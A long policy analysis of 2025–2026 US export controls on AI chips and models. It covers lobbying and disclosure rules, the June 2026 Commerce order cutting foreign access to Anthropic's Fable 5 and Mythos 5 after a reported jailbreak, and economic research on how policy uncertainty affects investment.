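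The replacement took effect on 19 November. It formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its control on the export of model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also addresses a gap in the old controls, which let Chinese companies that couldn't buy chips rent time on them in another country. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted from there.

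According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Commerce published the rule without asking for comments first, days after Huang had stepped down from Nvidia. The rule is 132 pages long, and officials had probably written most of it before the scandal that ended his tenure broke in early November. The scandal may have determined when Commerce acted rather than what it wrote, so the timing doesn't show that Nvidia lost its protection when Huang left.

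That scandal concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that BIS had been investigating since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Huang had admitted a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators and said that Kessler had given permission to contact them, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents declined to meet, and Kessler reportedly told them to handle the case by the book. Commerce later paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which now leads a criminal investigation, so the pause was probably not a favour to Nvidia.

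Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no charges and attributes most of its account to unnamed officials. Asked about Lutnick's part in the case, Trump said, "He might have delayed it". In December, insiders told CBS News that cases had "died inside Commerce" (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). If that is true and Nvidia had sought that outcome, it is capture even in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that congressional Democrats are examining whether Nvidia's contacts affected the inquiry.

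### The May order and Anthropic's bill

The postponement of the frontier-model order in May 2026 followed the same pattern of a late intervention and then a sudden change. If Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg called Trump, as reported, they probably helped to shorten the review. But OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the earlier draft, so the industry as a whole did not get its way, though a few people with access to Trump did.

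OpenAI's request for civilian testing shows how hard it can be to prove that lobbying influenced policy. On the day Trump signed the final order, OpenAI published a paper arguing that civilian scientists at CAISI should test models, but the order gave the leading role to the NSA. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the order anyway and visited the White House the next day. By October, Lutnick's Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was managing the reviews. This was roughly what OpenAI wanted, but the department had also wanted it for its own reasons.

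Companies lobby for regulation as well as against it. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators of models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

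If Congress had applied the court requirement to export controls too, a surprise like the June directive would have been much less likely, which would appeal to a developer. A safety advocate would object that the government would also have been unable to stop a model that was probably dangerous but not yet demonstrably so. Rules also raise a commercial concern. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that much of the cost of complying with them is fixed, so Anthropic could sincerely want safer AI and still benefit from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford.

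### Telling influence from agreement

The most direct study of AI companies' influence in Washington is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about who was influencing policy and how. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies shape which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mostly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. The study helps identify channels of influence, but it records what a small group believed before Trump's second term and can't show that any company changed a particular decision.

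Researchers have come closer to measuring influence in other fields. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules with the changes agencies made before finalizing them. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what other commenters wanted. This method needs a published draft, written requests and a final text, and executive orders and letters to single companies don't come with that record. The method could be used on the November chip rule, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may then revise it.

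Another approach is to look at what happens when someone loses access for an unrelated reason. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Huang's departure is a poor test of this kind, because the scandal gave officials separate reasons to get tougher on chip exports.

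For frontier AI, the most useful evidence would be what officials recommended before a company contacted them. If BIS staff had written in November 2025 that H200 sales were too dangerous, and Trump approved the sales after meeting Huang, with no new analysis in between, that would suggest Huang influenced the decision. If the staff had already recommended the sales, the meeting may not have mattered. It would also help to compare companies that made similar requests but had different access to the president.

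### Companies that lose

Spending more on lobbying did not win Anthropic favorable policy. The company had increased its lobbying spending in every quarter but one since the end of 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It outspent OpenAI early in 2026, yet the government banned its products and then cut off its foreign users. Some of that spending was probably a response to trouble with the government, so it would be wrong to conclude that lobbying caused it. OpenAI was on better terms with the White House, but in late June the administration pressed it to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved, PYMNTS reported.

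Companies also work against one another. Anthropic supported the diffusion rule that Nvidia opposed, and in 2025 it wanted parts of the rule made stricter. Amazon and Microsoft backed a bill to put American buyers of AI chips ahead of Chinese ones, but Nvidia successfully lobbied to keep it out of the annual defence bill. Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5 can be read as a company turning the government's powers on a competitor. Businesses outside AI push back as well. The recording industry's trade association paid lobbyists over $1 million in 2025 as it fought to protect copyright, according to Bloomberg Government.

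By June some in the industry were asking for less executive discretion. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, spoke of a "real need for a formal process". But industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers because they feared it might impose export controls on them, which suggests that the companies had not captured their regulator.

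Lobbying therefore explains some terms and exemptions better than it explains the overall record. It produces sudden reversals mainly because Trump can grant a request alone and reverse the decision when someone else asks. If changing the 90-day review had required a public proposal and two months of comments, Sacks could still have argued for 30 days, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have had time to answer him.

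### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

The usual remedy is to make companies and officials disclose their contacts. Federal law already requires quarterly lobbying reports, but they list the agencies that lobbyists contacted, not the officials or the dates. They also omit many of the most important conversations, because an employee who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a company doesn't count as a lobbyist. A chief executive can therefore usually call the president without registering.

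Some parts of the US government handle lobbying more openly. Anyone who privately presses the Federal Communications Commission about most pending rules must file a summary of the conversation, generally within two business days, so that opponents can reply before the commission votes. The White House office that reviews draft regulations publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders. Neither practice covers executive orders or export-control letters. Congress could require similar reports from any company that contacts officials about a frontier model, with a short delay before publishing details that would help an attacker.

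Requiring the president to report would be harder. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover records of visits to the president's own office, partly to avoid a constitutional problem. Congress could avoid some of that difficulty by requiring companies to report instead. Campaign Legal Center also wants more disclosure in elections, where both AI networks have linked non-profits that don't have to name their donors.

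Disclosure does little about an adviser who already shares the industry's interests. A criminal statute bars executive officials from working on matters that affect their finances, but it exempts the president and vice president and allows waivers. The White House gave Sacks waivers in 2025 for his investments in cryptocurrency and AI. Biden required his appointees to pledge not to handle matters involving their former employers for two years. Trump cancelled that pledge on his first day back in office, in the same order that revoked Biden's AI policy, so a lasting version would have to come from Congress.

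Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would deprive the government of some expertise, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The rules could require officials to sell those shares, or to stay out of decisions about a former employer, without barring them from government. Such rules would not cover friends of the president who hold no office. In their case, requiring companies to report contacts made on the companies' behalf would probably do more, though the requirement would not cover a call from someone like Sacks if nobody had asked him to make it.

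## What caused the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Eighteen days later the department dropped the requirement. All four explanations fit this episode: a new kind of model had just reached the public, agencies disagreed about it, Trump reportedly approved the order himself, and the head of another company had raised the alarm. But they predict different details, so the sequence of events helps to tell them apart.

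### Three models and an access list

Some reports mix up the three models in the dispute. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and limited it to chosen organisations through a security programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and passed questions about cybersecurity or biology to a different model. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, meant for Glasswing members.

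The trouble started over who had access to Mythos Preview. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and finance companies, then to about 40 more in consultation with security agencies. It later sent the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 others had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

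*South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic took several days to identify the additions and that officials began considering export controls in the meantime. Kim writes that the organisations had early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* shows that they were using Mythos Preview.

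The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the lab had cut off the telecommunications company without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan, also drawing on the Post, report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Although the June directive surprised the public, some officials had wanted one for weeks.

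### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, apparently believing the government had no objection. A person close to the company said officials had helped test the model and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

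Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models.

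The government may have prompted Amazon's complaint. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios found that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Most of what is known about Friday 12 June comes from anonymous sources. In Eastern time, their accounts run like this:

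- Early in the day: Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to one of them.
- 1 p.m.: The government calls Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat", according to a source at the company. The source says the caller gave no details.
- Later calls: Amodei argues that the jailbreak is a narrow one. Bessent tells him he is making a bad decision.
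- 5:21 p.m.: A letter from Lutnick arrives.
- About 10 p.m.: Users lose access to Fable 5.

Lutnick's letter did not restrict American customers, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) presents the shutdown as the only way to comply. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it extended the loss of access from foreigners to all users.

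### The legal basis

BIS usually works from a published list of goods and technologies. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). BIS doesn't normally have to publish a draft or ask for comments, because the letter addresses one company instead of setting a general rule and because Congress exempted most export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure.

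Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. If an American chipmaker shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer at its office in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule exempts permanent residents but covers people on work visas. It therefore covered some of Anthropic's staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

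The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

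An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the same section requires for identifying an emerging technology. In July, BIS head Kessler told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

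The second provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. A defender of the letter could reply that someone in Canada can share a login with someone in China in minutes. Anthropic already barred users in China, so repeating that ban would have added little.

A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

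Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one possible defence, that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes software in the form that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggested a better argument for Commerce, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. He wrote before the letter became public, however, and the letter restricted the models without mentioning particular answers.

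An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

The letter's legal grounds are not good evidence of its motive, because officials who want to act by the end of the day will use whichever power is quickest. Its reference to foreign military intelligence therefore doesn't show that this was what worried Bessent or Trump.

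### Two accounts of the danger

Sacks gave the government's side on social media, saying that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Officials also said that no other model on the market was as dangerous.

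Much of the criticism was about Anthropic's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said it had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat, and said that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that it had never refused to fix anything.

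Other officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" Trump's June order. Fox Business's sources said the government had told the company that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. But the order's review was voluntary, and agencies had until August to design it, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden uses. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, and said it relied on monitoring to catch attackers who got through.

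Many outside specialists sided with Anthropic. The company had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. On 14 June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration to lift the order, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Some signatories had an interest in the outcome. At least one, for example, worked for Nvidia, which had access to Mythos through Glasswing.

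Anthropic has the better case on the jailbreak itself, because it made a claim about GPT-5.5 that others could check, and officials offered little in public to rebut it. It was still reasonable for the government to want more time. Amazon found a narrow jailbreak within days of the launch, so someone else might soon have found a worse one, and a few more weeks would have helped agencies patch their systems.

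However, the jailbreak doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. Anthropic was giving that model only to selected organisations, and it had fewer safeguards to bypass. Its inclusion makes more sense if officials were still angry about the Glasswing list. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the order arose partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

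Some people suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) raised the possibility on the first night, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. The White House had led the effort to repair relations with Anthropic that spring, which makes simple revenge a less likely explanation. One official told Axios that "some of us said it was time to give them a chance", and that those people felt betrayed. The earlier dispute may therefore have made officials quicker to think the worst of the company.

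The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later also suggest that the government's concern went beyond one company. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after its launch.

### How the order ended

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 19 June Axios released an interview in which Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a threat to national security. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that he thought the company had "behaved very responsibly" after the order. Trump could consistently think that the company was cooperating and that its models were still risky. But the company had been called reckless at the start of that week, and its models were still offline when he called it responsible.

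On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, as first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Tom Brown had met Lutnick in place of Amodei, who had largely stayed out of the talks, and this reportedly reduced friction.

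Fable 5 remained blocked. According to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved its return, although other agencies thought it was safe.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards, and DW reports that the company agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with officials on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic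 broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

The reversal gave other developers little basis for planning. In July, Rasser (2026) pointed out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country still had no trusted, standard process for judging such risks. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A developer who hears this from the head of BIS may reasonably doubt that the review is voluntary.

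### Comparing the explanations

The reporting suggests that Commerce acted with the knowledge of the officials responsible for the June order. Bessent, whose department was helping to design the voluntary review, took Jassy's call and argued with Amodei. The NSA, which was also designing it, had been asking for export controls. Sacks, who had insisted that the review be voluntary, defended the letter. Quartz (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump personally authorised the restriction and put Lutnick in charge of the response. A single AI agency that answered to Trump would probably have sent the same letter.

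Fragmentation better explains why Anthropic thought it could release Fable 5. Part of the government helped test the model and apparently let the release proceed while another part was trying to restrict Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the order also conflicted with Trump's programme to export American AI systems to allies. But Trump had given that programme to Commerce, so this conflict was within one department.

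Amazon's mixed incentives weaken the lobbying explanation. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and would lose money if the company did badly. There is no public evidence that Jassy asked for a ban. The other companies that called officials could matter more, especially if any of them competed with Anthropic, but reporters have not named them.

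| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself is changing | Officials respond to a new ability, treat equally capable models alike, and relax when the danger falls | Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model open to the public, and Anthropic added safeguards before its return. Officials left GPT-5.5 alone, although Anthropic said it could find the same flaws | Good on why officials worried; poor on why they chose this remedy |
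| Agencies are divided | One office acts without the others, or they pull in different directions | BIS held no interagency review, and the Pentagon and NSA were slower than others to approve Fable 5's return. Senior officials from several departments supported the order itself | Moderate: fits the mixed signals before the order and the slow return, but not the decision |
| The president has wide discretion | Sudden action without a published standard, then a reversal on privately negotiated terms | Trump reportedly authorised the order about a day after Jassy's call. Lutnick withdrew it after private talks and kept the right to reimpose it | Strong on speed and form; says little about motive |
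| Companies lobby | A company asks for a decision that benefits it and gets what it asked for | Jassy raised the alarm and at least five other companies called. Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic | Good on timing; weak on motive |

Discretion is the highest-rated explanation in the table, but it is also the easiest to fit to events, since it would have fitted just as well if Trump had ignored Amazon's warning. It does explain how a remark on a Thursday phone call could lead to two models being offline by Friday night.

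The government and the companies probably still have records that could settle much of what remains uncertain. The letter's drafting history would be the most useful. If Commerce had a draft before 11 June, the dispute over the access list was probably the main cause and Amazon's warning only the trigger. If officials wrote the first draft that Friday, the jailbreak probably mattered more. Phone logs would show whether officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic before they gave it 90 minutes.

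The government's technical assessments matter almost as much. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, which he said was CAISI's job. If CAISI examined Fable 5 again after Jassy's call and found a serious danger, there would be a much stronger case that policy was responding to the technology. If it had only the tests from before the release, Kessler would have to explain why nobody objected then. The House members asked for these evaluations and for results from comparable models, which would show whether officials had held GPT-5.5 to the same standard.

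Amazon's messages with the White House would show whether Amazon volunteered its findings or officials asked for them. A list of the other callers would show which were Anthropic's rivals. A congressional committee could subpoena these records, although intelligence about the South Korean company may stay classified. The House members asked for an answer by 26 June.

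## Whether unpredictable policy deters AI developers

The June order kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. The harm to developers is greater if they now expect more orders like it, because a company that can't tell which rules will apply to a model has a reason to delay building it. Economists have studied this effect for decades, mostly in industries that change much more slowly than AI.

### Why a company might wait

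Suppose a developer is considering a project that costs 100, none of which can be recovered. The project will be worth 160 if the government settles on permissive rules and 60 if it settles on strict ones, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Investing now yields 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 60 − 100, or 10 on average, so the project looks worthwhile.

But suppose the government will settle the rules within a year. The developer could wait and invest only if they turn out to be permissive. Discounted by 10 per cent because it comes a year later, the expected profit is 0.5 × (160 − 100) / 1.1, or about 27. Waiting is better than investing now, even though investing now is profitable on average, because the developer avoids spending 100 on something worth 60 if the rules turn out to be strict. The economist Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, made this argument in 1983.

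Competition can make investing now better than waiting. If rivals launch first, the project will have a lower value, V, a year from now, even under permissive rules. Waiting then yields 0.5 × (V − 100) / 1.1, which equals the 10 from investing now when V is 122. So the developer should invest now if a year's delay would reduce the project's value of 160 by more than 38, or roughly a quarter. In frontier AI, a year is long enough for the best model on the market to fall well behind its competitors, which may be why companies keep spending despite the uncertainty.

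Three other changes to the example, each made separately and without competition, also remove the advantage of waiting.

| Change to the example | Invest now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 27.3 |
| The rules matter less: the project is worth 120 or 100 | 10 | 9.1 |
| The developer can recover 95 of its 100 if the rules are strict | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| Whichever rules the government adopts have only a 60 per cent chance of lasting | 10 | 9.1 |

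The last row most resembles US policy. Waiting helps a developer only if it learns something by doing so. A company that held back in June 2026 until the White House had finished its testing framework would have learned in August that the framework existed, but perhaps little more. Developers have less reason to wait for the next set of rules when officials can change them by letter. A single pending decision may therefore delay investment more than permanent confusion does.

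Unpredictable policy should discourage training and releasing risky models more than it discourages building data centres. If the government blocks one model, a data centre's owner can rent the chips to other customers. The developer can't recover the electricity or researchers' time spent on training the model, although it can still use the model internally.

### What economists have measured

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) introduced the best-known measure of policy uncertainty. It counts articles in ten leading American newspapers that contain a word for the economy, a word for uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House". To check the automated count, students read 12,000 articles, and an index based on their judgements closely matched the automated one (a correlation of 0.86).

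The economists then studied about 21,600 listed companies between 1985 and 2012. When the index rose, companies that sold more to the federal government cut their investment more. For a company that made a quarter of its sales to the government, the rise in uncertainty from 2006 to 2012 implied a fall of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2 per cent.

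That figure doesn't apply directly to frontier developers, who make most of their money from private customers. The results for regulated industries are more relevant, but they vary widely. Baker and colleagues estimate that doubling the uncertainty about health policy is associated with a fall of roughly 0.8 percentage points in the investment rate of health-service companies, while doubling the uncertainty about financial regulation is associated with a fall of only about 0.1 points among financial companies. Nobody knows which of these industries AI resembles more.

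Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion used a version of the same index to study corporate investment more broadly. According to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), they estimated that doubling policy uncertainty lowers quarterly investment rates by about 8.7 per cent on average. The effect grew for four or five quarters and could last for eight, and it was stronger where investments would have been hard to reverse. Companies made up for the delay once the uncertainty passed, but that took two or three years. Such a delay, which a carmaker can tolerate, would cause a frontier developer to miss several generations of models.

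A weakness of both studies is that recessions make policy harder to predict and also make companies invest less. Elections help separate the two effects because their dates don't depend on the economy. According to Tulane University, Candace Jens studied 8,200 American companies from 1984 to 2008 and found that they cut capital spending by an average of 5 per cent before an election for governor in their home state, and by up to 15 per cent if the race was close. Tian, Wang and Ye, in *How Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Venture Capital?*, found that close governors' races also reduce venture capital investment, especially where investors would find it hard to sell their stakes.

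This is stronger evidence that uncertainty itself causes the delay, but it is less useful for estimating how long the delay would last in AI, because an election ends on a known day and the winner usually stays for four years.

### Companies with several regulators

If divided agencies are the main problem, *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2022) is the more relevant study. The researchers used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, into 100 topics, and calculated each agency's share of the text on each topic. A topic's fragmentation is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. The score is zero if one agency writes all the text, and 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375, if one agency writes three-quarters and another writes the rest. The researchers then weighted the topics for each company by how much space its annual report gave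 them.

Companies with more fragmented regulation did worse the following year, even compared with others in the same industry. A one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation went with:

- overhead costs 3.8 per cent of a standard deviation higher
- productivity 3.2 per cent of a standard deviation lower
- return on assets about 5 per cent of a standard deviation lower
- about six fewer direct competitors, where the median company had 26

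The first three effects are small, but the effect on competition is more striking. In their summary of the published paper, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2026) add that small companies were more likely than larger ones to leave an industry. Inconsistency between agencies seemed to do more harm than duplication. The effect on overhead costs was about a fifth smaller when companies dealt mostly with topics on which agencies wrote their documents jointly, which supports the case for joint rules over merging agencies.

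The study would miss most of what happened to frontier developers in 2026, though. It excluded presidential documents, so it would not have counted Trump's June order, and the government never published its testing framework in the Federal Register. The study also found that companies facing more fragmented regulation spent less on lobbying, presumably because it was harder to know whom to lobby. AI developers have been spending more, perhaps because they have concluded that a few people at the top make the decisions that matter.

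There is little evidence about AI in particular. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025 to test whether shares that move with different kinds of AI news earn higher returns. The link was reliable for only one kind of news. Shares that rose most with it earned about half a percentage point a month more than those that rose least, after adjusting for other risks.

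That category was labelled "misinformation", but its peaks came mostly from policy news, such as the European Union's AI Act, executive orders and voluntary safety commitments. Shen reads such news as a sign that policy is becoming clearer, and found that companies with high investment rates were more exposed to it. If that reading is right, investors want higher returns for owning shares in companies that suffer when AI policy is unclear, which makes it more expensive for those companies to raise money.

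That condition is doubtful, because a new executive order can just as easily make policy less clear. The latest article is also from December 2025, before the government had ordered any developer to cut off foreigners' access to a model.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Investment in AI has grown sharply while policy has changed direction. Venture investors put $109.3 billion into AI infrastructure and hosting companies in 2025, up from $47.4 billion the year before, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. AI accounted for 64.5 per cent of all US venture investment by value that year, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the venture industry's trade association, NVCA.

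Large technology companies themselves spend even more. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect capital spending of roughly $200 billion, $180 billion and $125 billion for the year, much of it on data centres for AI. The total of about $500 billion is more than 50% above their 2025 spending.

These figures rule out the claim that unpredictable policy scares developers out of investing, but not that it has a moderate effect. If uncertainty had lowered investment by Gulen and Ion's 8.7 per cent, the three companies would have planned to spend nearly $550 billion without it, and the missing $48 billion would be hard to notice in such a boom. The companies also made their plans before Mythos Preview, when the administration still seemed committed to leaving them alone. Most of the money was for data centres, the kind of investment that a sudden order against one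 model threatens least.

### Releases and customers

The effects on releases are easier to see. By late June 2026 the government was restricting the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. In remarks that PYMNTS took from Politico, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" and said it would soon hurt companies' profits. Khan is not a neutral observer, but his description was fair for those few weeks. By the autumn the big developers were releasing new frontier models again.

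Anthropic's losses from the shutdown are hard to estimate. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and the order didn't affect the company's older models. Anthropic lost little from customers who went back to an older model for the 18 days, but much more from any who moved to OpenAI and stayed there. Anthropic also had no unsold stock, whereas Nvidia's unsold stock made the sudden halt in H20 chip sales so expensive.

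The lasting damage to developers may come from customers protecting themselves. A company that builds a product on one model now has to plan for losing it in an evening. The obvious precaution is to keep a second supplier's model ready, which means writing and testing instructions for both models and probably giving up features that only one supports. This adds to the customer's costs and makes it easier for a rival to win the customer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew the same lesson two days after the order, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026): "It is never a good idea to have one option". If foreign buyers choose a second option from another country, American developers as a group lose sales.

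The industry's requests for clearer rules are also some evidence that the uncertainty harms it. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Politico that his group wanted to avoid "an ad hoc process and a one-off license process" for releases. The Next Web (2026) reported that the industry was preparing a joint push for a framework and wanted Washington to put it into an executive order or a law. These requests are stronger evidence than routine trade-association complaints because asking for a formal process invites the government to regulate companies that had benefited from a hands-off policy for a year.

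One specific request was for an agreed scale of jailbreak severity, which officials and developers lacked when the dispute over Fable 5 began. A source told Axios that the government might not have imposed export controls if such a scale had existed (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). It would have helped Amodei and Bessent settle how serious the jailbreak was, but it would not have helped with the earlier dispute over access to Mythos Preview.

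### Smaller developers

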